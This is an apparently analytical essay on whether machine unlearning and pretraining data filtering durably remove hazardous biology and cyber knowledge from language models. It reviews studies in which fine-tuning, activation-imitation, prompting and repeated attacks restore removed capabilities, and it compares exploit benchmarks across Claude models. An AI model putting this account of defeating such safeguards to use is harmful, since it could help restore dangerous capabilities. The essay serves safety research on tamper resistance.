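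*Minor Component Unlearning* (MCU) changes the loss of an existing unlearning method. Before calculating the loss, it subtracts the part of the activations that lies along their average direction and their few most dominant components. In the two-number example, a token with activations (8, 0.5) becomes (0, 0.5), so the training mainly changes the second number.

The best version combines MCU with two earlier techniques. *MLP Breaking* disrupts the output of the parts of each layer that researchers think store facts. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations* (CIR) filters dominant directions out of the weight changes.

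### How much comes back

The researchers tested the method using Deeb and Roger's procedure, retraining the model on some of the facts and then asking it about the others. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's scores on the held-out questions. Guessing scores 25 per cent, and the last column shows the retrained model's lead over guessing as a share of the original model's lead. SAM, or sharpness-aware minimisation, is a rival technique for finding weights that can be changed slightly with little effect.

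| Subject and method | Original | After unlearning | After retraining | Share of original lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, RMU | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 64% |
| Biology, MLP Breaking + CIR | 64.0 | 22.1 | 29.7 | 12% |
| Biology, MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 64.0 | 25.9 | 31.4 | 16% |
| Biology, MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.0 | 22.8 | 26.4 | 4% |
| Cyber, RMU + CIR | 57.6 | 28.0 | 50.5 | 78% |
| Cyber, RMU + CIR + MCU | 57.6 | 31.7 | 43.3 | 56% |
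| Cyber, MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 57.6 | 26.2 | 28.5 | 11% |
| Cyber, MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 57.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 | 20% |

In the best biology result, the model scored 1.4 points above chance after retraining, compared with 39 for the original. This is far better than the older methods, for which Deeb and Roger found recovery rates of at least 88 per cent. Unlike TAR, the method also preserved the model's general knowledge, on which it scored 64.5 per cent against the original's 65.1.

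Much of the improvement came from the earlier techniques. MLP Breaking and CIR together had already lowered the biology score after retraining to 29.7 per cent. On cybersecurity, adding SAM to them worked better than adding MCU. A low score before retraining can be misleading. RMU with CIR scored 28.0 per cent on cybersecurity before retraining but 50.5 per cent afterwards, most of the way back to the original model's score.

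The test sets are small. The biology set has 144 questions, and the researchers held out a fifth, or about 29. They scored the model by the probability it gave to each right answer, which is less erratic than counting right answers, but a difference of a point or two still means little. The results also depend on how many components the method subtracts. When it subtracted only two, the biology score rose from 20.3 to 36.7 after retraining. The researchers chose the number of components partly by how well the model withstood this same retraining attack.

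They also tested a stronger attacker, who had the original model and trained the unlearned one to imitate the original's internal activity. A model unlearned by gradient ascent recovered completely, while the best MCU version rose only to 28.0 per cent on biology and 28.7 per cent on cybersecurity. This is a useful stress test, but anyone who had the original model would use that instead of attacking the unlearned one.

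### Erasing a fact and keeping it out

The retraining test shows whether knowledge is still in the weights, so a good result is evidence that unlearning does more than hide it. But a person who wants to use the model for harm can teach it the subject again, even if none of the old knowledge remains.

The MCU experiments hardly test that. The attacker trained on about 350 short sentences, repeated many times, with three sentences stating the relevant facts for each biology question. None was meant to give away the answers to the held-out questions. A real attacker would look for text that covers exactly what the model lacks, and might use whole textbooks and journals. The argument that minor components stay hard to restore also applies only if the attacker has related text but not the missing facts.

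TAR aimed at this harder target by trying to stop a model from learning the hazardous subject even when attackers trained it on that subject. Outside testing found the defence weakest against this kind of attack. So the newer work has made progress on removing knowledge from the weights, but there is much less evidence that any method can keep it out.

There may be a limit to how well any unlearning method can withstand further training. An attacker can change all of the model's weights, and with enough data and training can make it learn almost anything a model of its size can learn. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard, and that developers can only hope to make this onerous. They also say that methods applied after pretraining might never be able to deeply remove some kinds of knowledge. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine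 Unlearning for AI Safety*, warn that a model may rebuild a removed capability from the harmless knowledge that remains.

### From surviving a test to binding a holder

Even if an unlearned model withstands all 26 attacks its developer runs, someone who has the weights may still be able to recover the removed knowledge. The developer chose those attacks before the release, whereas an attacker can choose one afterwards, having studied the weights and probably the developer's paper.

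An attacker can train the model for more steps than the test allowed, which matters if extra steps keep eroding the protection, as the formula for minor components implies. They can also repeat the attack. If it works in one run out of five, a developer that runs it once will probably record a successful defence, but an attacker who runs it ten times has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

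An attacker also doesn't have to use fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete standard, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources. Łucki and colleagues recovered RMU's missing biology this way. Casper and colleagues list other changes that can weaken a model's safety, such as deleting some weights, merging two models, or storing the weights with less precision. According to their review, researchers had not yet studied these changes as attacks on tamper-resistant methods. The later MCU experiments didn't cover jailbreaks or reduced precision.

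Time also favours the attacker. A released file stays as it was, while attack methods improve and computing gets cheaper.

A successful test therefore shows only that the attacks tried, with the amount of data and training used, did not restore the knowledge. The unlearning would bind someone who has no stronger attacks and no more data or training to use.

### Whom a higher cost would stop

Defenders of this research can reply that unlearning doesn't have to stop everyone to be useful. Few people who might want a biological weapon know how to fine-tune a language model, and some of those who do would give up if it took weeks instead of an afternoon. Qi and colleagues grant that the defences they broke may still make an attack harder in some cases.

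This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it works less well for a model that anyone can download. If one capable person restores the knowledge and publishes the result, everyone else can use it, however hard the restoration was. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models to disable their safeguards, and have shared some models built for harmful uses. The removal therefore protects against unskilled users only if it also withstands the most skilled person willing to share a restored model, or if websites find and take down the restored copies.

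A stolen model is different, because if the thief keeps it secret, nobody else can do the work for them. But anyone able to steal weights from a well-guarded company, or buy them from someone who did, can probably also hire people who know how to train a model.

Tamper resistance may be most useful against a customer who fine-tunes through the developer's own service, where the developer sets the budget B. The developer can limit the number of steps, inspect the data and refuse to run any other kind of attack, so resistance to a few hundred steps might be enough. It would have to count all of a customer's jobs toward the same budget, and it might miss harmful data that the customer had disguised. It would also have to test the model against the largest job it allows, with many random seeds, and judge the model by the worst result.

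## Is knowledge that was never learned harder to put back?

A developer that uses unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge from a model can go back to the original unless someone deletes it. By filtering its pretraining data instead, the developer can avoid ever having a model with that knowledge. In that case, a thief inside the company's network would find no unrestricted copy, and the company would have none to give an official who demanded one.

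The developer still has the unfiltered data and can train on it later. It may also have an unfiltered model, since researchers who test a filter usually train one for comparison. If it doesn't, it can't restore the knowledge in the easiest way, by going back to the original weights. Whether filtering also makes the knowledge harder to restore by fine-tuning is an empirical question.

### How a filter works

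O'Brien and colleagues started with about 410 million web documents, far too many for people to read and expensive to check with a large language model, so they first screened them with a simple text search. To choose the search terms, they had a language model pick out technical terms from the papers in the WMDP biology forget set, then dropped those that were also common in general biology papers. This left 6,178 terms. Every document with fewer than two of these terms passed the screen, nearly 92 per cent of the total.

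The next stage was a classifier, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. It estimated the probability that each document the search had flagged was hazardous. In the main version, the filter removed any document with an estimated probability above about 1 per cent.

Finally, they trained models from scratch on what remained. They repeated some documents so that the filtered models got as much training as the unfiltered one. Even when the classifier ran on every flagged document, filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing as training.

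They compared two main filters. The strict one removed every document that the word search flagged, without using the classifier. The weaker one did the same for the first 500 billion tokens but used the classifier for the last 50 billion, which contained more scientific text.

### Two kinds of mistake

A filter can miss a hazardous document (a *false negative*) or remove a harmless one (a *false positive*). Suppose a corpus has a million documents, of which 10,000 are hazardous. A broad filter removes 19,600 documents, 9,800 hazardous and 9,800 harmless, and misses the other 200 hazardous ones.

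A narrower filter removes 9,000 documents, of which 8,500 are hazardous and 500 harmless. The model now trains on almost all the harmless text, but also on 1,500 hazardous documents instead of 200. *Recall*, the share of hazardous documents that a filter catches, has fallen from 98 to 85 per cent. *Precision*, the share of removed documents that are hazardous, has risen from 50 to 94 per cent.

The word search was a broad filter, because its list included terms such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", which appear in plenty of harmless writing. In tests on labelled documents, its recall was 98 per cent, and its precision was 58 per cent on one set and 44 per cent on another. Its precision was probably lower on ordinary web text, where hazardous papers are much rarer. O'Brien and colleagues also tried removing only the documents that the classifier rated more likely hazardous than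 not. This removed 0.94 per cent of the pretraining documents, compared with 8.42 per cent for the word search alone.

### What the filtered models lacked

WMDP's biology questions are easy to game. Someone who always picks the longest answer scores 46 per cent, and three language models could answer 405 of the 1,273 questions from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues set those 405 aside. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and checked which answer it assigns the highest probability. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 25 on both hazard tests. The last column averages four standard tests of general ability.

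| Model | Hazard questions, options shown | Hazard questions, options hidden | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strict filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Weaker filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

The strictly filtered model did no better than guessing when the answer options were hidden. When they were shown, its lead over guessing was more than half the unfiltered model's, though some of that may be skill at eliminating bad answers. Filtering hardly changed general ability. But the unfiltered model didn't know much hazardous biology to begin with, so the experiment tests whether filtering can prevent a modest amount of learning.

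For comparison, the researchers applied *circuit breaking* to the unfiltered model. This method trains a finished model so that hazardous text produces activations unrelated to the original ones. Before any tampering, circuit breaking did about as well as filtering, slightly better with the options shown and slightly worse with them hidden.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned circuit-broken models and filtered models on Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models' hazard scores did not change, because those models had no hazardous knowledge for the harmless text to restore.

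### Ten thousand steps

An attacker could still teach a filtered model the subject. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their models on the 24,453 papers in the WMDP biology forget set. They went through the set twice, totaling 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The longest comparable attack they found in earlier work ran for 3,000 steps. The set included the papers that the test questions were based on, so the attack came close to teaching the model the answers. This makes it a harder test than Deeb and Roger's retraining test, in which the attacker's text leaves out the answers.

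The filtered models resisted fine-tuning for the whole run, withstanding more than ten times as much as the models with circuit breaking. They were weaker against an attack that directly alters a model's internal activity. The attack raised their scores a good deal when the answer options were visible but not when they were hidden, so the researchers suspect it mostly made the models better at guessing.

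O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a large amount. Anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run more, and a few thousand extra cost very little. They expect getting the data to be harder. They guess, based on what WMDP and its training texts cost to make, that a good fine-tuning set might cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time. Truly hazardous material could be harder to assemble than these research papers. Nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

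Filtering also seems to work better for some targets than others. O'Brien and colleagues attacked models that other researchers had pretrained on data with toxic text filtered out, and found that these models were not consistently harder to make toxic than unfiltered ones. Their explanation is that a model can be abusive without knowing any particular facts, whereas scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the documents. If that is right, filtering should work best on knowledge that few documents contain.

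### Anthropic's experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report a similar experiment at Anthropic. They tried to filter out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. The headline result is that filtering reduced harmful knowledge by 33 per cent. In raw scores, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Since guessing scores 25, the calculation is:

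share of knowledge kept = (30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 67 per cent

The drop of 2.9 points is small, but well outside the margin of error of 0.4 points on each score. The filtered model kept two thirds of the little hazardous knowledge the unfiltered model had. The filter did not significantly damage general knowledge, code or prose. When the team made the filter more aggressive, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology.

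Choosing a classifier was harder than the test scores suggested. The most accurate one used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. Chen and colleagues used a much smaller model to scan everything, then tried having Sonnet recheck what the small model flagged. With that second check, filtering slightly raised the hazard score instead of lowering it. They suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the model-written documents they had used to test the classifiers.

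To produce the harmful test documents, the team prompted a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that doesn't refuse harmful requests. One of the other classifiers they tried relied on a model they had fine-tuned on harmful documents. So a company may use an unrestricted model to build the filter for its next one. Filtering the next model doesn't bind the company if it can still use the unrestricted one and that model is capable enough.

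Chen and colleagues didn't test how well their filtered models withstand fine-tuning.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Hazardous and harmless text often appear on the same page, so Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for the hazardous knowledge and biology as the related knowledge the models were supposed to keep.

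In their corpus, a document classifier flagged 18 per cent of documents as medical, but only about half the tokens in those documents were medical. Yet 77 per cent of all documents contained at least one medical token. Filtering whole documents therefore removes a lot of non-medical text and still leaves a lot of medical text in.

Their classifier judges each token by the words on both sides of it, since a word like "virus" may refer to a disease or to a computer program. They then tried two ways of filtering. With *masking*, the model reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. With *removal*, a blank marker also replaces those tokens, so the model never sees them.

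On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored about the same as guessing. They did slightly worse at biology and no worse at other subjects. After training as chatbots, they could still produce medical words but seldom used them correctly. For example, when asked how adults usually get botulism, the model trained with masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

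### A slowdown of 7,000 times

The most striking number in the paper is a 7,000-fold slowdown in learning medicine. It compares two amounts of computing:

slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model ÷ computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

Suppose, with invented numbers, that unfiltered models trained with 1, 100 and 10,000 units of computing have prediction errors of 5, 4 and 3 on medical text. A filtered model trained with 10,000 units has an error of 4. An unfiltered model reaches the same error with 100 units, so the slowdown is 10,000 divided by 100, or 100 times.

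Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. They plotted error against training compute for the unfiltered models, joined the points with straight lines on logarithmic scales, and used the lines to estimate how much compute an unfiltered model would need to match each filtered model's error. The largest model trained with tokens removed had used more than 7,000 times that amount, and the largest trained with whole documents removed had used about 30 times. Both ratios grew with model size.

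The 7,000 estimate is less certain than it looks. If training data grows in proportion to model size, as it did here, compute grows roughly with the square of the number of weights. The smallest model would then have used about 1/900 as much compute as the largest. A model trained with 1/7,000 as much would be smaller than any in that range, so the estimate seems to depend on extending the trend line beyond the measurements. Prediction error also exaggerates the effect of token filtering, because the method works by not training the model to predict the filtered tokens. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this for masking, which is one reason they also used exam questions.

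The slowdown measures how little medicine the model learned. To measure how hard that knowledge was to put back, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion weights, token removal slowed learning 7,000-fold, but recovery took 13 times as many tokens as after RMU, a weak unlearning method. The figure was 3 times after masking and only 1.5 times after document filtering.

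The table sets these results beside those from two other teams. The SGTM experiments of Shilov and colleagues included models trained on filtered data.

| Experiment | Subject removed | Model size | Fine-tuning needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, documents | Hazardous biology | 6.9 billion | Over 10 times that for circuit breaking |
| Shilov and colleagues, documents | Encyclopaedia biology | 254 million | 6.5 to 7 times that for RMU |
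| Rathi and Radford, documents | Medicine | 1.8 billion | 1.5 times that for RMU |
| Rathi and Radford, token removal | Medicine | 1.8 billion | 13 times that for RMU |

All three teams found that filtering resists fine-tuning better than methods applied afterwards. Their estimates of how much better differ, partly because they used different subjects, filters and definitions of recovery. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) summarises the work of O'Brien's team and of Rathi and Radford as showing that filtering takes "orders of magnitude" more computing to undo. That overstates the result of Rathi and Radford, whose document filter fell far short of one order of magnitude.

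Larger filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones in medicine, but an attacker could restore the missing knowledge with a smaller share of the computing used in pretraining. Resistance also declined with size in models treated with RMU, and it declined faster.

### Training against the subject

A filtered model's only defence against learning the subject later is that it starts with less knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tried to add another by mixing false biology into the last stage of pretraining, so that an attacker would first have to overcome the false information. It didn't work. Fine-tuning attacks became slightly slower on one test, but on other tests the false documents tended to raise the models' hazard scores, perhaps because even text that only resembled biology helped them guess.

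Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success with a blunter method, alternating ordinary pretraining on filtered data with gradient ascent on the unwanted text. Medical knowledge again stood in for hazardous knowledge. After this training, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers as after filtering alone to make a model with a billion weights match an unfiltered one.

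If this holds up, keeping a subject out of a model would help even when the attacker has good training material. But it is one result, and TAR also looked strong until outsiders changed the attack. The defence can also reduce general ability somewhat, though Glarou and Jaggi found a better trade-off in larger models.

### Missed documents and lost biology

A filter has to be very accurate if a model can learn a subject from small amounts of text. OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 language model, on English documents, but the model learned some basic French because a few of them contained French phrases. Rathi and Radford cite this as a reason to filter tokens. They also switched some of their classifier's labels at random and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective.

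Larger models generally learn more from each example, so the same few filtering mistakes could matter more in a leading commercial model. If a corpus contained a million hazardous documents, a filter with 98 per cent recall would leave 20,000 of them in, nearly as many as O'Brien and colleagues used for their attack. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse in models able to learn a dangerous subject from the few examples the filter misses. Their largest model is too small to show whether this happens.

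To avoid missing hazardous documents, a developer can remove everything that looks at all suspicious. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, this kept more medical knowledge out of the models but made them worse at everything, though larger models could recover some of their ability in other subjects from the remaining text. Biology is the subject most likely to lose useful knowledge, so a developer that sells to drug companies will be reluctant to go far with this.

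Filtering also has to start early. When Rathi and Radford turned their filter on 40 per cent of the way through training, the slowdown was about ten times smaller than when they filtered from the start. A company therefore can't get most of the benefit by taking a half-trained model and filtering only the remaining training data.

They suggest that a developer could offer a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. The developer wouldn't have to train the second model from scratch, because most of the effect of filtering comes early, and they expect that adding the missing material later would be reasonably efficient for a developer though still expensive for an adversary. Offering the second model would help the drug companies, but it would also put a capable version back on the developer's servers.

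### Filtering in released models

Rathi and Radford report that most leading laboratories already use basic filtering of training data for safety, citing documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. But O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers whose publications they examined gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. Without those details, an outsider can't tell whether a model has no knowledge of a subject or was only trained on less material about it.

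Developers of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, have been more specific. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports that the makers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, other animals and plants, and that the makers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. Both teams relied on filtering before anyone had measured how well it withstands fine-tuning in models of this kind. The study tests this by training protein models of several sizes on data with different amounts of filtering.

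### Who has the documents

Someone who downloads a language model whose training data was well filtered can't restore the missing subject with a few harmless examples, although that would work after most unlearning. They need a lot of relevant text and the skill to choose it. That may stop a person with a rented processor and no training in biology, but it is much less of an obstacle for a virologist or a government laboratory, since they may already have the relevant papers.

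The developer is in the best position to put the knowledge back, because its filter has already found the material an outsider would have to search for. O'Brien and colleagues saw some risk in sharing such material even though theirs was a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge, and they chose not to publish what they had removed.

An employee with access to the removed documents and ordinary fine-tuning equipment could start teaching the model the subject without a new pretraining run. The same goes for a thief who copies the documents along with the weights. A company that wants its filter to bind either of them has to guard those documents as closely as an unfiltered model, or delete them.

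## Does removing knowledge remove the ability?

Someone can give a filtered model the biology it lacks without retraining it, by pasting the right paper into the prompt or connecting the model to a search tool. A capable model may also work out some of the missing biology on its own. Removal doesn't bind a principal who can easily recover the knowledge, even if the weights no longer contain it.

### Facts, skills and reasoning

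How far removing knowledge removes an ability depends on what the task requires. A heating engineer repairing a boiler needs facts, such as the pressure at which that make should run. She also needs the practical skill to check things in a sensible order, handle the parts and notice when a repair isn't working, and the general reasoning to infer the cause of a fault she has never seen before. A manual would give an untrained person the facts in a minute, but not the engineer's skill. If the engineer lost the manual, she could still work out some of its contents by examining the boiler.

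A language model's abilities also divide roughly into factual knowledge and practical skill. The practical skill is carrying out long tasks on a computer, where the model has to try something, read the error and change its plan. Unlearning and filtering mainly target facts. The developer chooses documents to define what should be removed, then usually checks the result with factual questions. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP's biology questions test factual knowledge, while real hazardous ability may also require interpreting images or using tools over many steps.

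Filtering may also remove some skill if it removes the only texts that demonstrate it. A developer can also hold back skill directly by leaving certain tasks out of the later training in which a model practises and earns rewards for success. No developer wants to remove general reasoning, because customers pay for it.

### With the paper in the prompt

To test whether filtered models could use knowledge given to them in the prompt that they hadn't learned in training, O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers in the WMDP forget set. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory, and that a layperson would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. When the prompt included the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well.

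The test was easy by design. For each question, the researchers gave the model a short abstract that contained the answer, so it only had to read it. Combining forty papers into a workable plan would be much harder, especially for a model without the background knowledge needed to understand them. The experiment doesn't show how well a filtered model would do on that task.

Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text, did better than filtering here. Models treated with it resisted answering correctly even when the prompt contained the answer, probably because the method responds to a text's subject regardless of its source. Suppression can therefore stop a model from using information in its prompt, which removal can't do. O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining circuit breaking with filtering. But no defence held when they fine-tuned the models and then supplied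 the abstract, so the combination may constrain a user who can only send prompts, but not someone who has the weights.

They also see a use for a filtered model's ability to read material that was left out of its training data. A company that sells access could put the hazardous papers in a database and let the model search it only when serving trusted users. Everyone would use the same weights, and the company would control the database. This would help a vetted virologist, but the company could also use the database for its own purposes.

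### Working out what no paper says

Anthropic said in June 2026 that its models beat the specialised protein models in the test on gene-therapy virus shells through biological reasoning alone, without explicit training for the task.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model it released in July, describes the method. Each model received 1,000 altered shell sequences from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics and estimated how likely each was to form a working shell. It had no examples with known answers and no internet access, and could submit its predictions only once. In the strictest version, it also had no protein model to consult. The baseline was ESM-2, which learned from protein sequences much as a language model learns from text.

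The sequences were unpublished, so the models can't have memorised the results, and there was no paper stating them for a filter to remove. But Anthropic told the models which virus it was and expected them to draw on published research about how its shell forms. A model that had never seen that research might do much worse, and Anthropic doesn't report testing one. Anthropic also describes the task as the simplest version of a complex prediction problem.

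Another test in the system card comes closer to measuring reasoning without stored facts. Anthropic gave Opus 5 a set of RNA sequences and their scores, but very little information about where the sequences came from or what the scores measured. The model had to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Dyno had already given the task to 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology. Opus 5's average result on each part was above the 75th percentile of their results.

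Knowing about particular viruses would have helped little with this task, which mostly requires statistics and programming. A developer can't remove those skills without ruining the model for ordinary work. But the model also needed measurements to analyse, which someone had to produce in a laboratory.

Removal should therefore work best on facts that don't follow from anything else. A model can't deduce the year a village built its clock tower, but it may be able to deduce the likely effect of a mutation from general knowledge of proteins.

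### Two models with less training in hacking

Cybersecurity offers the closest thing to a natural test of withheld ability. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it conceded that the model trailed Mythos Preview, which it was keeping from the public over safety concerns (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026). In its announcement, Anthropic said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities during training, meaning it tried to lower them while sparing the model's other abilities. It didn't say how it did this or how well it worked.

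Opus 4.7 was notably better at software engineering than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, but the commentator thezvi writes in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that the two were similar at cybersecurity. This could be because training successfully reduced Opus 4.7's cybersecurity ability, or because the improvement in programming didn't carry over to hacking. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing it with a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the reduction.

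Opus 5 gives clearer evidence. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it chose not to train the model on cyber tasks, as it had with the previous version, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 still improved substantially at those tasks, which Anthropic attributes to its greater general ability. Anthropic doesn't say that it removed writing about security from the pretraining data, so Opus 5 probably learned facts about security without practicing the tasks.

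Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 and with Mythos 5, the restricted version of the model it sells to the public as Fable 5. It turned off the safeguards for these tests. The main one, OSS-Fuzz, used about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects. From each one, the model had to find a flaw without hints and then try to turn it into an *exploit*, a working attack. In the Firefox test, the model started with crashes that an earlier model had found in the browser and only had to produce an exploit. ExploitBench was similar but used known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. CyScenarioBench, designed by the security company Irregular, tests attacks that take several stages.

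| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox, full exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench, full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them. The OSS-Fuzz exploit counts are too small to support the exploitation gap on their own. If the two models were equally good at exploiting flaws, 17 successes would still split at least this unevenly by chance about one time in twenty. The Firefox result is much stronger evidence, because both models succeeded often and the gap is still wide.

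Leaving cyber tasks out of training may have kept Opus 5 behind Mythos 5, but it didn't keep Opus 5 near the level of Opus 4.8, the model it replaced. Anthropic left these tasks out of both Opus models' training, yet full exploits rose from 2 with Opus 4.8 to 99 with Opus 5 on ExploitBench, and from 22 to 131 on Firefox.

### What else could explain the gap

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that Anthropic presents the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 as deliberate. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator thezvi also attributes the gap partly to training that Anthropic avoided. The tests can't confirm this, because the models may differ in other ways.

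Mythos 5 may be a larger model, and a larger model might do better at the hardest step of an attack whatever its training. Anthropic's announcement of Opus 5 doesn't give either model's size, but Mythos 5 is twice the price, which is weak evidence that it is larger. However, on Anthropic's index of general ability, which combines many benchmarks, Opus 5 scores 162.1 and Mythos 5 scores 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error. A difference in general ability is therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

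Other differences in training could explain the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic didn't say in its launch announcement how much cyber practice Mythos 5 had, so it isn't clear how much the two models' practice differed. Opus 5 also has a weakness outside cybersecurity. Anthropic asked both models to run a 24-hour protein-design project on their own, with a budget of $10,000 and a target of 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice. The first time, it dropped part of the goal and produced 17 unranked designs. The second time, it produced none. Anthropic says the model kept getting stuck checking its own work.

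Anthropic doesn't mention withholding protein design from Opus 5's training. If the model struggles with long, open-ended projects of any kind, that could also explain some of its trouble with exploits. But three runs are very little evidence, and Anthropic reports strong results for Opus 5 on long programming tasks.

Anthropic also ran every test in the table itself, though outsiders designed some of them. By contrast, the UK's AI Security Institute independently tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated company networks and judged it similar to Mythos 5, according to findings reproduced in the system card. In one simulation, the model completed the whole attack in eight of ten attempts.

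The two sets of results may be compatible. The institute built its networks with weaknesses common in real ones, such as outdated software and reused passwords, and no one actively defended them. Attacking such a network may require less skill at writing new exploits, which is where Opus 5 was weaker. If so, holding back exploit practice would do little to protect the organisations with the poorest security.

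### Why biology and cybersecurity may differ

O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to suit precise knowledge that few documents contain, and much hazardous biology seems to be of this kind. A person who has the facts still needs a laboratory and the practical skill to work in it. A language model can give advice on laboratory work but can't do it, so removing the facts takes away much of what the model could contribute, though it takes away less as models get better at design.

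Hacking depends much more on ordinary programming. To find a flaw, a model has to trace how a program handles its input, which is also how a programmer finds a bug to fix. Developers work hard to make models good at this. A model can also write and run an attack itself, see at once whether it worked, and try again, so it can make up for some missing knowledge by trial and error. In biology, each trial may take someone days in a laboratory.

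Some cybersecurity knowledge is as specific as anything in biology, such as the details of a particular flaw that nobody has fixed yet. But a list of such flaws is less useful to a model that can find flaws in nearly four fifths of its targets without hints.

Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 5 show how hard it is to separate attack from defence by removing knowledge. Filters outside the model let anyone use it to look for flaws in *source code*, the human-readable form of a program, which the program's developers have. They block the same search in compiled programs, the machine-readable form, because the person searching is more likely to be an attacker. They also block writing exploits. Security professionals can apply to have some of these blocks lifted. The rules depend on what people are likely to do with the result, which would be hard to build into the model's weights.

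### Who is still slowed down

Anyone who has to find the missing knowledge and give it to the model still loses time, and people who know the least about the subject lose the most. In the test with abstracts, the researchers had already found the missing knowledge. A real user has to realise that something is missing, find the right paper and recognise when a paper is wrong or doesn't apply.

Small differences in judgement add up over a long project. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project requires 20 choices of source, and one bad choice ruins it. An expert who chooses correctly 99 per cent of the time has about an 82 per cent chance of getting all 20 right, while a beginner who chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time has about a 12 per cent chance. A model that knew the subject could have corrected many of the beginner's mistakes, so the beginner loses far more than the expert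 when the developer removes that knowledge.

Anthropic has two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known kinds of weapon. It meets the second if a well-resourced team developing a new weapon could use it in place of a world-leading specialist. Removing facts should reduce the first danger more than the second. A well-resourced team can find and judge papers itself, and it mostly wants reasoning and skill from the model, which removal leaves in place.

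A search tool weakens this protection, because the model can then look for the papers itself. The beginner still loses time if the model knows too little about the subject to search well or to tell good papers from bad. The test with abstracts doesn't show whether this is the case, since the models didn't have to search. A company can limit what its own service searches, but someone who runs downloaded weights can connect any search tool.

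The developer loses very little ability, since it can give the model access to the filtered-out documents without retraining it, and can hire people who understand them. A state with its own biologists is in much the same position if it can get the model.

Beginners again lose the most in cybersecurity. An experienced attacker could use an unguarded Opus 5 to find flaws and then write the exploits alone, while a beginner would need the model for both. Pasting in a manual may not help much, because practical skill is harder to put in a prompt than facts are. Anthropic could add the skill by training the model on the tasks it had left out, but it may not need to, since Opus 5 gained most of its skill at writing exploits without such training.

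## What could bind the developer itself

To bind itself, a developer has to give up every easy way of getting the capability back and then convince outsiders that it has done so. Both steps are difficult, but convincing outsiders is harder because nobody can tell from examining one model what other models its owner has stored.

### What the developer would have to give up

A developer could recover the removed knowledge most obviously from the original weights, but also from several of the many other things it collects while building a model.

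| What the developer holds | How it leads back to the capability |
|---|---|
| Original weights | Ready to run at once |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Slightly less trained versions of the original |
| Removed modules | Restore a subject when put back |
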